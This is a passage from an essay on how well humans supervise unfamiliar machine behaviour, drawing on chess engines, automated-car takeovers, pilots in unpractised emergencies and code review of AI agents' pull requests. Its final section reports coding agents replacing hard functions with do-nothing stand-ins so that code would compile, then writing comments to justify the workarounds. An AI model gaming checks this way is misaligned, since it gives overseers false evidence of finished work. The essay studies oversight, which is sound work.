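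Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called the move strange, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo some months earlier, said he had never seen a human play such a move, and then came to admire it. AlphaGo won the game.

DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, reported that the program had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. That estimate came from a network trained on human games. A similar network could measure how far a state or a move lies outside human practice, and developers could use it to find the labels that deserve the most doubt. But it would measure what people in general do, and one labeller's experience may be quite different.

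AlphaGo's move 37 mostly puzzled the commentators, who were right to call it strange, though the story is often told as one of experts failing to recognise a brilliant move. Fan Hui changed his mind during the game, so he saw the point of the move before he knew the result. The story is famous partly because AlphaGo won. In the fourth game AlphaGo again played a series of strange moves, but these were mistakes, and Lee won.

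A supervisor has to tell good unusual moves from blunders, and can't do so by strangeness alone. Rejecting every odd-looking move would have meant throwing out move 37, but a supervisor who learned from that move to trust AlphaGo would have approved its blunders two games later. Commentators' judgments of all AlphaGo's unusual moves, recorded before anyone knew what followed, would be much better evidence than their reaction to move 37 alone.

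Strong players can also find it hard to tell whether a machine chose a move. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost the second game of his match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. The computer had passed up a chance to win pawns and instead played a quiet move that restricted him. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he suggested a person had intervened, which IBM denied. He had played computers many times, but his idea of how they played came from weaker ones. He was also under great pressure and had just lost, so the incident is weak evidence of how well players do in general.

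Experts can learn a particular program's style if they have enough of its games. Schut and colleagues mention that people who studied AlphaZero noticed that it often advanced the pawns at the edges of the board. They also mention research into whether human players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas. If they have, these pawn moves will become a less reliable sign of AlphaZero, just as Belle's defence stopped being a sign of Belle once grandmasters had practised it. Investigators of suspected cheating in chess go beyond impressions by comparing many of a player's moves with an engine's choices and asking whether they match too closely for someone of that rating.

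Whether a judge can identify a machine's move matters less to the accuracy of a label than whether knowing the source changes their judgment. Researchers could test this by showing all the players the same moves, but telling half the players that a human chose them and the other half that an engine did. If players rated a bad move higher when they thought an engine had chosen it, the developer could improve the labels by hiding where the moves came from.

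### Where chess stops being a guide

The rules of chess stay the same however odd a position is, so Browne and Leko could work out the queen-and-rook ending by thinking, and the grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's lines once they saw them. A person judging an AI system in another field may not know which of the usual rules still hold, what the system can do, or how other people will respond to it.

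Chess players also get the quick, clear feedback that many supervisors of AI systems lack. A game lasts a few hours at most, and afterwards an engine can point out the mistakes in seconds. Players also agree on the aim of the game, so chess experiments can't test judgements of value.

For these reasons, accuracy could fall more in other fields than in chess. But experts would probably misjudge a typical state reached by an AI less often than the AlphaZero study suggests. Its puzzles came from a search for ideas that people don't have, and most of the states a machine reaches in ordinary use are easier and more familiar.

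## Taking back control from an automated car or aircraft

Unlike a chess player in a strange position, a driver taking over from an automated car may have no time to stop and think, and may not know whether the car or the driver is in control.

The driver's role depends on the type of automation. Adaptive cruise control controls the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, while the driver steers. *Assisted driving*, or Level 2, also steers, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible for safety. In *conditionally automated driving*, or Level 3, the driver can do something else until the car issues a *takeover request*, usually a sound and a message on the dashboard.

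### From the alert to steady driving

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, timed the steps that follow a takeover request. On a Swedish test track, 33 people sat in a car that seemed to drive itself, but a hidden driver controlled it from the back seat. They could read or use a phone or tablet. After the request, they took 0.8 seconds on average to glance at the dashboard, 2.7 seconds to put a hand on the wheel and about 3 seconds to look at the road. They switched the automation off after 4.5 to 5 seconds.

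A driver who looks up still has to work out where the other vehicles are and what they are about to do. Psychologists call this understanding *situation awareness*. People lose it when they do something else or when their minds wander during a dull drive. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that regaining it takes time, which a sudden failure may not allow. The driver then has to choose between braking, steering and doing nothing. Researchers can't observe that choice directly, so they usually infer it from the first movement of the wheel or pedals.

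Even a driver who makes the right choice may control the car badly at first. People who are steering look where they want to go and their hands follow their eyes, but this coordination breaks down when the car steers itself. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an obstacle-avoidance experiment in which drivers whose car had been steering had less stable control after taking over and came closer to a collision.

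A driver who takes over from an automated car can have full control of it for several seconds while knowing little about what is around it. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) describes a study in which 30 people drove on public roads for an hour and received four takeover requests each. They always switched the automation off within ten seconds, but took 15 seconds to return to watching the road as much as they did in ordinary driving. After 72% of the requests, they first looked at the dashboard, where the message was. In about 5% of cases, they switched the automation off without looking ahead at all.

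### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined *takeover time* as the time from the request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first action. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds and had a mean of 2.7 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

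The table shows how much takeover time changed when a study compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer | Six or more |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds longer | Five or fewer |
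| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.29 seconds longer | Six or more |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds shorter | Five or fewer |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second shorter | Six or more |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds shorter | Five or fewer |

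Age made no clear difference to takeover time, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time depends partly on how soon drivers want to act, and that older drivers may be more cautious.

The effect of having been through one takeover before is the closest these studies come to measuring unfamiliarity. Drivers responded one second sooner the second time, which is a large difference when the average is 2.7 seconds. But they also had reason to expect a second takeover and had practised the movements. Being able to anticipate a request saved about half a second by itself, so expectation could explain much of the gain. The faster responses also don't show that drivers understood the situation better.

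This effect also means that published average takeover times may be too short. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers came from drivers who had just practiced. Someone whose car has driven for months without asking for help would probably be slower. Some drivers in these experiments never responded, and the averages leave them out.

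A fast response can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured only time, and they note that several studies found drivers braking or steering dangerously hard when time was short. A driver who spends an extra second checking the mirrors before changing lanes has a longer takeover time but is probably safer.

The *time budget* is the time between the car's request for the driver to take over and the point where the car can no longer cope. Each extra second of budget adds about 0.27 seconds to takeover time, according to *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, a review by McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues that Pipkorn and colleagues cite. Drivers therefore use about a quarter of the extra time before taking over and have the rest to deal with whatever is ahead.

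Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that outcomes improve as the time allowed rises above the time the driver needs, but get worse if it becomes much too long. A driver who gets a request and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The review doesn't give the number of seconds at which outcomes start to get worse.

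A time budget based on the average driver would also be too short for many people, since a minority take much longer than the rest. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang et al., 2026) proposes that the car predict how long its current driver will need and add a margin. The proposal covers only takeovers the car can foresee, such as those at the end of a motorway section. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the car needs a way to protect itself without the driver.

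Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take back control, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a draft United Nations rule that let a car start a manoeuvre to reduce the danger if nobody had responded after at least ten seconds. All 30 drivers in the public-road study would have met a ten-second limit, but most would still have been watching the road less than usual when it expired.

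### Drivers who crash while watching the obstacle

In assisted driving, the car may fail to detect a hazard and so never prompt the driver to take over. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested how drivers respond in that situation, using three test-track experiments with 106 people. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed two of those experiments, with 76 drivers, in more detail.

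Each driver spent 30 minutes supervising a car that followed another vehicle almost perfectly, at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told the drivers to watch the road and intervene whenever necessary, and had warned them that the car might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty of the drivers had classroom training on this. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long got a message to watch the road.

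At the end of the drive, a garbage bag or an inflatable car came into view in the lane, about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the object was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The test car didn't brake or give any warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, about a third had no hand on the wheel at impact, about half had not started to steer, and none braked.

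| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Required to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Not required to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Inflatable car in the lane | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Garbage bag in the lane | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would handle the object | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Keeping their hands on the wheel didn't make drivers less likely to crash, or make them steer sooner. The kind of object made little difference either, although drivers reacted to the inflatable car about two seconds earlier. Trust had by far the strongest association with crashing.

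High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at almost the same point, about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. In signal detection terms, high-trust drivers seem to have been as good at noticing the object but to have had a stricter criterion for intervening. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that high-trust drivers let the object grow larger in their view before acting because they were waiting for the car to respond.

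Waiting for the car to act would have been reasonable if the car had been able to detect the object, since a supervisor who grabs the wheel at every hazard gets little benefit from the automation. But the only sign that the car wouldn't act was that it hadn't acted yet, and by the time this was clear, there was hardly any room left to steer.

After the drive, 95% of those who had crashed said they had expected the car to act. People who have just hit something may remember trusting the car more than they did, which weakens this evidence. Pipkorn and colleagues also collected the trust ratings after the event, and they treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not a proven cause.

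Inattention probably contributed too. Shortly before the object came into view, the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. Most of those who crashed had also paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Trust and inattention are hard to separate, because someone who trusts the car has less reason to watch it.

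### The same obstacle after a takeover request

In a 2022 experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues repeated the event with the inflatable car. After 30 minutes of apparently automated driving, 17 people received a takeover request nine seconds before they would reach the inflatable car, and 16 received it 18 seconds before. Another 15 drove with adaptive cruise control, so they steered throughout and got no request. None of the 48 drivers crashed.

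| Driver's role before the event | Warning | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising a car that steered itself | None | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Free to look away | Request at 9 seconds | 17 | 0 |
| Free to look away | Request at 18 seconds | 16 | 0 |
| Steering, with adaptive cruise control | None | 15 | 0 |

The first row comes from the earlier experiments and includes only drivers who encountered the inflatable car, to make the comparison fair. The two groups were different people tested at different times, but a gap between 8 in 30 and 0 in 33 is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, a true crash rate of up to about 9% could still produce zero crashes among 33 drivers.

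People who had been allowed to read their phones did better than people who had been told to watch the road. The takeover request made it clear to the phone readers that they were now responsible for driving. Even the later request came six seconds before the vehicle in front moved aside, and by then they had switched off the automation and were driving normally. The experiment shows that people can deal with an obstacle after an orderly takeover, but not that they can take over in the middle of an emergency.

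The timing of the request did affect how well they drove. Drivers who received it late swerved more sharply than the cruise-control drivers, and those who received it early steered most gently. Some of the early group needed the extra time. Two failed to switch off the automation on their first try, and another had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook.

The cruise-control drivers are the most useful comparison for explaining the crashes. All 15 avoided the same obstacle without a warning, at about the same speed. If their true crash rate had been 27%, the chance of seeing no crashes would have been about 1%. So the scene wasn't too strange or difficult for an ordinary driver, and three seconds was enough for someone who knew they had to steer.

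### Pilots and emergencies they have not practised

Airline pilots provide a better test of unfamiliarity because they rehearse emergencies until the right response is routine. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment in which Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies arose as they do in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they hadn't met before.

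As in the study of chess openings, the same people faced both versions, so differences in ability can't explain the result. The pilots also knew the right procedures, because they had just carried them out. They seem to have had trouble recognising which emergency they were in. Geven says that ordinary drills don't let pilots practise this step.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. In a standard drill, pilots know what is going to happen and when, so a new version of an emergency is also more of a surprise. The new versions may also have been harder to diagnose. To separate surprise from unfamiliarity, researchers could present the standard version without notice and tell pilots in advance that an unusual one was coming. If pilots did badly only when they were surprised, practising more kinds of emergency might not help much.

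Training can also teach a response that is wrong in a slightly different situation. A wing *stalls*, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Airlines used to train pilots to keep the aircraft level when responding to an approaching stall. In February 2009, the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 repeatedly pulled the nose up instead of lowering it, and the aircraft crashed in Buffalo. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* points out that this was consistent with his training to maintain level flight.

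A single accident can't prove that training caused the mistake. If training did cause it, the mistake was systematic, and other pilots with the same training would probably have made it too. After the crash, US investigators recommended that airlines train pilots on full, unexpected stalls, including some in which the autopilot disconnects.

No training programme can include every emergency. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a 2022 review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many different states for checklists to cover them all. They also predict that unexpected events will become rarer and more unusual as automation improves. Pilots would then have to take over less often, but in stranger situations and with less recent practice.

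### How much unfamiliarity explains

These experiments can't show what percentage of the errors came from each cause, but misplaced expectation seems to have been the main cause of the test-track crashes. The cruise-control group shows that neither the obstacle nor the lack of time was enough to cause a crash. Inattention probably made things worse, but most of the drivers who crashed looked at the object for several seconds and still didn't act in time.

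Unfamiliarity may have mattered in a different way, because the drivers knew about obstacles but had never seen this car fail to detect one. They had heard about its limits, then spent half an hour watching it drive without a mistake. In Hogarth's terms this was a wicked environment, since each minute of the uneventful drive gave them more reason to rely on the car in the one situation where they shouldn't have.

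The pilots' errors are better evidence than the drivers' that unfamiliar situations themselves impair judgement, because the pilots struggled to work out what was happening and what to do about it, whereas the drivers struggled to decide whether to do anything. A person teaching a robot through human-gated DAgger has to make both kinds of judgement.

A more direct test for cars would vary how strange the road scene is while keeping the warning, the time available and the difficulty of the manoeuvre the same. For example, some drivers could take over just before reaching an ordinary broken-down car, and others just before reaching an automated car that had stopped at an angle no human driver would choose. If the second group made more mistakes, unfamiliarity would be the most likely reason.

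### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so they may take more risks or respond less urgently. They also get incomplete information about how the car is moving. Pipkorn notes that simulators often get the direction of an effect right but not its size.

Simulator studies also tend to use the most dangerous events, because staging them on a road would be unethical. In many of these studies, the takeover request comes just as the hazard appears. The driver then has to put down a phone and find the wheel, while drivers in the comparison group are already driving and can respond immediately. This preparation time alone could explain a worse result after automation, even if the driver's judgement was unaffected.

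In one simulator study cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers who had five or seven seconds to respond to a takeover request steered late, left their lane or accelerated and braked two to three times as hard as manual drivers. A test-track experiment in Pipkorn's thesis found much smaller effects. Seventeen drivers were asked to take over five or six seconds before a set of roadworks came into view, and all got through without hitting a cone. Either the real car or the earlier request could explain the difference.

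Aviation has a similar problem. *Negative transfer of training*, a report on stall training, warns that the stalls pilots work through at their own pace in a simulator differ from the ones that surprise them in flight.

Test tracks have limits too. The participants in these Swedish experiments were Volvo employees, though none worked on automated driving. They knew they were in a study, and a researcher sat behind them. Half an hour with a new car also can't show what people do after a year with their own.

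### What happens on real roads

Takeovers in real cars can be faster than those in simulator studies. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers that took 1.14 seconds on average during tests of self-driving cars by four manufacturers. But these were test drivers whose job was to watch for problems, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly an owner would respond to a takeover request while reading.

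Even test drivers can stop watching the road. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its backup driver was watching television on her phone. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes this crash and reports that investigators of collisions involving assisted driving identified overreliance as a contributing factor. Drivers also commonly misunderstand what these systems can do, or lose track of which mode the car is in. These findings fit the test-track results, but crash investigations cover only failures, so they can't show how often drivers step in successfully.

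*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with people who use Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Some had let their attention slip until the car prompted them to take over. Others had accidentally switched the system off when the wheel jerked in their hands or when they were trying to get the car to detect their hands on the wheel.

Accidental takeovers matter if a developer uses takeovers as training data, because the car could record a human intervention when nobody had made a judgement. An accidental takeover after the wheel jerks may at least be evidence of a steering problem, but one caused by the driver nudging the wheel too hard is no evidence of how well the car was driving.

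## Reviewing code written by AI

A programmer reviewing code has more time than a driver whose car has just handed back control. The programmer can read a change twice, run it, or leave it until the next morning. But they are still judging something they didn't make, and if they miss a fault, it may not be discovered for months.

Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that stays out of the main program until somebody approves and *merges* it. A *coding agent* is an AI system that can read a project's files, edit them, run tests and open a pull request with little or no help.

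The reviewer has to work out what the change is supposed to do, which the author may have only partly written down. They then read the changed lines and enough of the surrounding code to see what else depends on them. Since they can't try every input, they look more closely where something suggests a problem, such as an error the code ignores or a missing test. Finally, they approve the change, ask for corrections or reject it.

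### Signs that mean less when the author is an AI

Reviewers judge code partly by its author. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions the author's record on the project, their knowledge of the part they are changing and how they respond during the review. If someone has maintained a payment system for ten years, a reviewer can reasonably assume that they know its unusual cases. An agent's record is a weaker guide, because its developer may have recently replaced the underlying model.

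Other signs are in the code itself. People who choose clear names and lay out their code neatly have often been careful about the logic too. A language model produces neat code whether or not the logic is right, so neatness is no longer what Kahneman and Klein call a valid cue. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, adds that a second person, thinking differently, can often spot a human programmer's mistake, but faulty AI code tends to look plausible.

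In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) interviewed a game developer who took oddly complex code as a sign that the person who wrote it probably had a reason. The developer didn't assume this about code written by an AI.

Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change won't work. Spinellis points out that when an agent writes the change and it passes the automatic tests, nothing forces the reviewer to understand the code. The reviewer can then approve the change while wrongly believing they understand it.

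It is also harder to find out why the author made a particular choice. According to *Agentic Code Review* (2026), an essay by the engineer Addy Osmani, agents often reason at length before they write code, but that reasoning rarely appears in the pull request. The essay quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A reviewer can ask the agent to explain itself, but the explanation may not match what led to the code.

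AI and human code also have different faults. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared human code with the output of three language models. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, with more unused parts and leftover debugging, but it also contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. A reviewer who checked it less carefully because it was simple could miss them. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well have different weaknesses, so reviewers may have to keep relearning what to look for.

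Reviewers could be more careful with AI code if they knew which code it was. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers couldn't reliably recognise AI code without help. Labels solve that problem, but the paper warns that reviewers may stop noticing them once nearly every change has one.

Reviewers say they are more cautious with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI pull requests. About 65% said they trusted the AI ones less at the start, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained, 44% said they would block an AI change, compared with 19% for a human one.

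People may not do what they say they require. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about programming with AI, only 25% said they read every line of AI code thoroughly before running it. All but one of them had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This isn't an error rate, since it doesn't show how many changes each person had accepted. Most programmers have probably also accepted code with subtle bugs from their colleagues.

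### Experiments with known faults

Early research mostly studied people writing code with an AI assistant. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in AI-written code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and neither shows how well people review a finished change from a modern agent.

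Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, come closer to measuring this. An *assertion* is a line of code that checks whether a result has a required property and raises an error if it doesn't. Some researchers hope that people can review a few assertions instead of a whole program. Kaufman and Murali used 26 short Python functions, each with one correct and one faulty assertion from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, whether each assertion matched what the function did.

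| | Correct assertion | Faulty assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements that were right | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when the judgement was right | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when the judgement was wrong | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

The hit rate is therefore 49% and the false-alarm rate 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6, only a little better than guessing. The criterion is positive, at about 0.3, so the programmers leaned towards approval.

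The reviewers' confidence averaged about four out of five whether they were right or wrong, so asking them how sure they were would not have helped a developer find the wrong judgements.

People who caught a faulty assertion took longer than people who accepted it, but the extra time may have come after they noticed the problem. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. When they judged one to be wrong, they had usually worked through an example that broke it, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. If that accounts for the extra time, making an unsuspecting reviewer wait another 26 seconds would achieve little.

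One faulty assertion was especially hard to spot. It tested a function that returns the values two lists have in common, once each. The assertion works in most cases but wrongly requires repeats, so if 1 appears twice in the first list and once in the second, it requires two 1s in the result. Only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the fault, so a majority vote would have approved it. The correct assertion for the same function got 92% approval, so nearly everyone approved whichever version they saw.

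The opposite happened with a function for matching brackets. People rejected the faulty assertion 82% of the time, but they rejected the correct one just as often. These figures are rough because each version of each assertion had only about 14 judges on average. They still show that an overall hit rate of 49% can combine faults that nearly everyone catches with faults that hardly anyone catches.

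The researchers also found that written explanations generally didn't help, even when they were accurate. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than exact ones, and people who read the incomplete explanations were more confident than people who had no explanation.

The experiment didn't include human-written assertions, so it can't show that AI authorship caused any of the errors. Logical faults in a dense line of code may be hard to find whoever wrote it. The results are slight evidence against unfamiliarity with assertions as the main cause. If it were, people with more practice writing them should have done better, and the researchers found no sign of that.

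### Whether reviewers defer to the machine

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, produces two kinds of error. An error of *commission* is following a machine's bad advice, and an error of *omission* is missing a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, Spinellis writes that a reviewer might wrongly accept a duplicated routine or fail to notice a missing test.

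Psychologists first studied the effect in aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse overall than those without. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and some followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

Researchers can test for the same bias in code review by showing everyone the same code but telling only some of them that an AI wrote it, so that any difference in their judgments comes from the label. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) did this in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asking 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, with participants accepting incorrect revisions more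 often when the code was complex.

Khojah and colleagues showed 32 practitioners four files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but labels credited parts of it to a fictional AI tool. An eye tracker showed that participants spent longer looking at those parts, up to 60% longer for complex code. However, the distance their eyes jumped between points didn't change, which suggests that they read no more closely. Several participants believed they had been more thorough. The researchers planted faults but didn't score whether anyone found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

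Rahman and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which 37 students accepted code changes slightly less often when a label attributed the changes to a machine. Automation bias would have had the opposite effect. Together, these studies give no reason to think that people become lenient just because they believe an AI wrote the code.

That doesn't rule out automation bias, because the participants had no history with the supposed AI author. The drivers on the Swedish test track had spent half an hour watching the car steer perfectly before it failed, and a programmer may have spent months merging an agent's work without trouble. A label in a one-hour experiment can't reproduce that history. Anthropic found that testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Their trust may have grown with experience, although boredom would have the same effect.

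The evidence for errors of omission is better. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. The AI reviews drew the developers' attention to particular places. According to a summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), developers with the AI reviews found a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

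Automation bias, volume and unfamiliar design can all lead a reviewer to approve a bad change, so researchers need to vary each one separately. To test for automation bias, they can change who reviewers are told wrote the code. To test for volume, they can put the same pull request in a queue of five or a queue of fifty. To test for unfamiliarity, they could plant the same fault in two equally complex versions of a change, one written the way the team normally writes code and the other in a style that only an AI would choose. The first test has been the most common, perhaps because it only requires a different label. None of these experiments included the third test, so they don't show how much unfamiliar design contributes to what reviewers miss.

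### What happens to agents' pull requests

Open-source projects publish their pull requests, so researchers can study real reviews. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests by coding agents from 116,211 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Several other researchers have used this collection, so their results aren't independent of each other.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 pull requests by AI agents that had a final decision, all in projects with at least 500 stars, and found that 61% were merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects rejected 46% of 3,225 fixes proposed by four agents. Microsoft reports that engineers working on .NET, its software for building and running programs, merged 535 of 878 pull requests (61%) by GitHub's agent over ten months.

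*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison showing that, within the same popular projects, reviewers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. Another study found the same for Claude Code when comparing pull requests from the same people on the same projects, so the difference is unlikely to be due entirely to weaker programmers using agents.

Pull requests are often rejected because reviewers abandon them or somebody else has already done the work, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that reviewers are good at spotting faults. Acceptance doesn't reliably show careful reading either. About 11% of the 11,048 pull requests had no comment from any person. Rahman and colleagues cite *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which compared human comments on AI and human pull requests, as evidence that many agent-written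 changes get no human review. When people get involved, they often guide the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. According to a study cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), automated reviews already outnumber human ones in projects that adopt agents.

Review time is hard to measure from these records, which show when a pull request was opened and closed but not how long anyone spent reading it. Osmani cites a study of 33,707 agent-written pull requests in which about 28% merged almost instantly. Another study, of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through more rounds with AI code than with human code. Both findings could be true if reviewers approve small changes with little scrutiny and struggle with large ones.

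Companies that sell tools in this market report more dramatic figures. Faros AI says that as teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long and 31% more pull requests merged with no review. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared 320 pull requests co-authored by AI with 150 written by people alone, and reports about 1.7 times as many issues per pull request in the AI group. Both companies benefit if customers worry about AI code, so their numbers are worth checking.

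*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) identified which merged pull requests caused later bugs by tracing the faulty code in bug fixes back to the pull request that introduced it. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs less often than human ones in every quarter of development, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter.

This seems to contradict CodeRabbit's finding, but CodeRabbit counted issues that a review could raise, while the researchers counted bugs in code that had already passed review. Reviewers may have removed the worst AI changes, or agents may have worked on easier tasks. The tracing method also finds only bugs that somebody has noticed and fixed, so bugs in AI code that nobody fully understands may go uncounted for longer.

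### More changes for the same reviewers

Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a week, 10% of them have a defect, and the reviewers catch 60% of the defects. Ten changes are defective, the reviewers stop six, and four get through. So 4% of all changes pass review with a defect. In general:

defects let through = *N* × *p* × (1 − *h*)

where *N* is the number of changes, *p* is the share with a defect and *h* is the hit rate.

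Now the team starts using agents and produces three times as many changes, with the same number of reviewers. If the reviewers had six minutes for each change before, they now have two, which is how long the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment took to reject a single faulty assertion. Suppose the hit rate falls to 40%.

| Changes a week | Share with a defect | Hit rate | Share of all changes that pass with a defect | Defects let through each week |
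|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 60% | 4% | 4 |
| 300 | 10% | 60% | 4% | 12 |
| 300 | 10% | 40% | 6% | 18 |
| 300 | 5% | 40% | 3% | 9 |

The share of changes that pass review with a defect rises by half, from 4% to 6%, but the number of defects that get through is four and a half times as high. To keep letting only four through, the reviewers would have to catch 87% of all defects with a third of the time for each change.

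In the last row, the agents write code with half as many defects. Each merged change is less likely to contain a defect than at the start, but the program still gains more than twice as many defects a week as it did then. A manager who looked only at the defect rate per change would think things had improved even though users would see more bugs.

The hit rates in this example are invented, and I know of no reason to expect exactly this fall.

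The real fall could be smaller, especially if the extra changes are short or routine. But the volumes are realistic. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a Microsoft team of nine engineers with 1,211 pull requests in one day. If the nine had split the reviews and done nothing else for eight hours, they would have had about three and a half minutes for each pull request.

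### What replaces reading every line

Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used an Anthropic model to convert Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The million-line conversion took 11 days, and Sumner put most of the human effort into the process that produced the code.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and saved the result as a guide. He then tried the process on three files before moving on to the other 1,445. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the Rust version and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

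The code then went through automatic checks. Rust's *compiler*, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects code that breaks certain rules, and at one point it reported about 16,000 errors. After the agents fixed those, they worked through Bun's existing tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

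The checks needed supervision too. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced some of the difficult functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. People can therefore learn new signs of trouble to replace the ones that no longer work, at least if they watch the agents closely.

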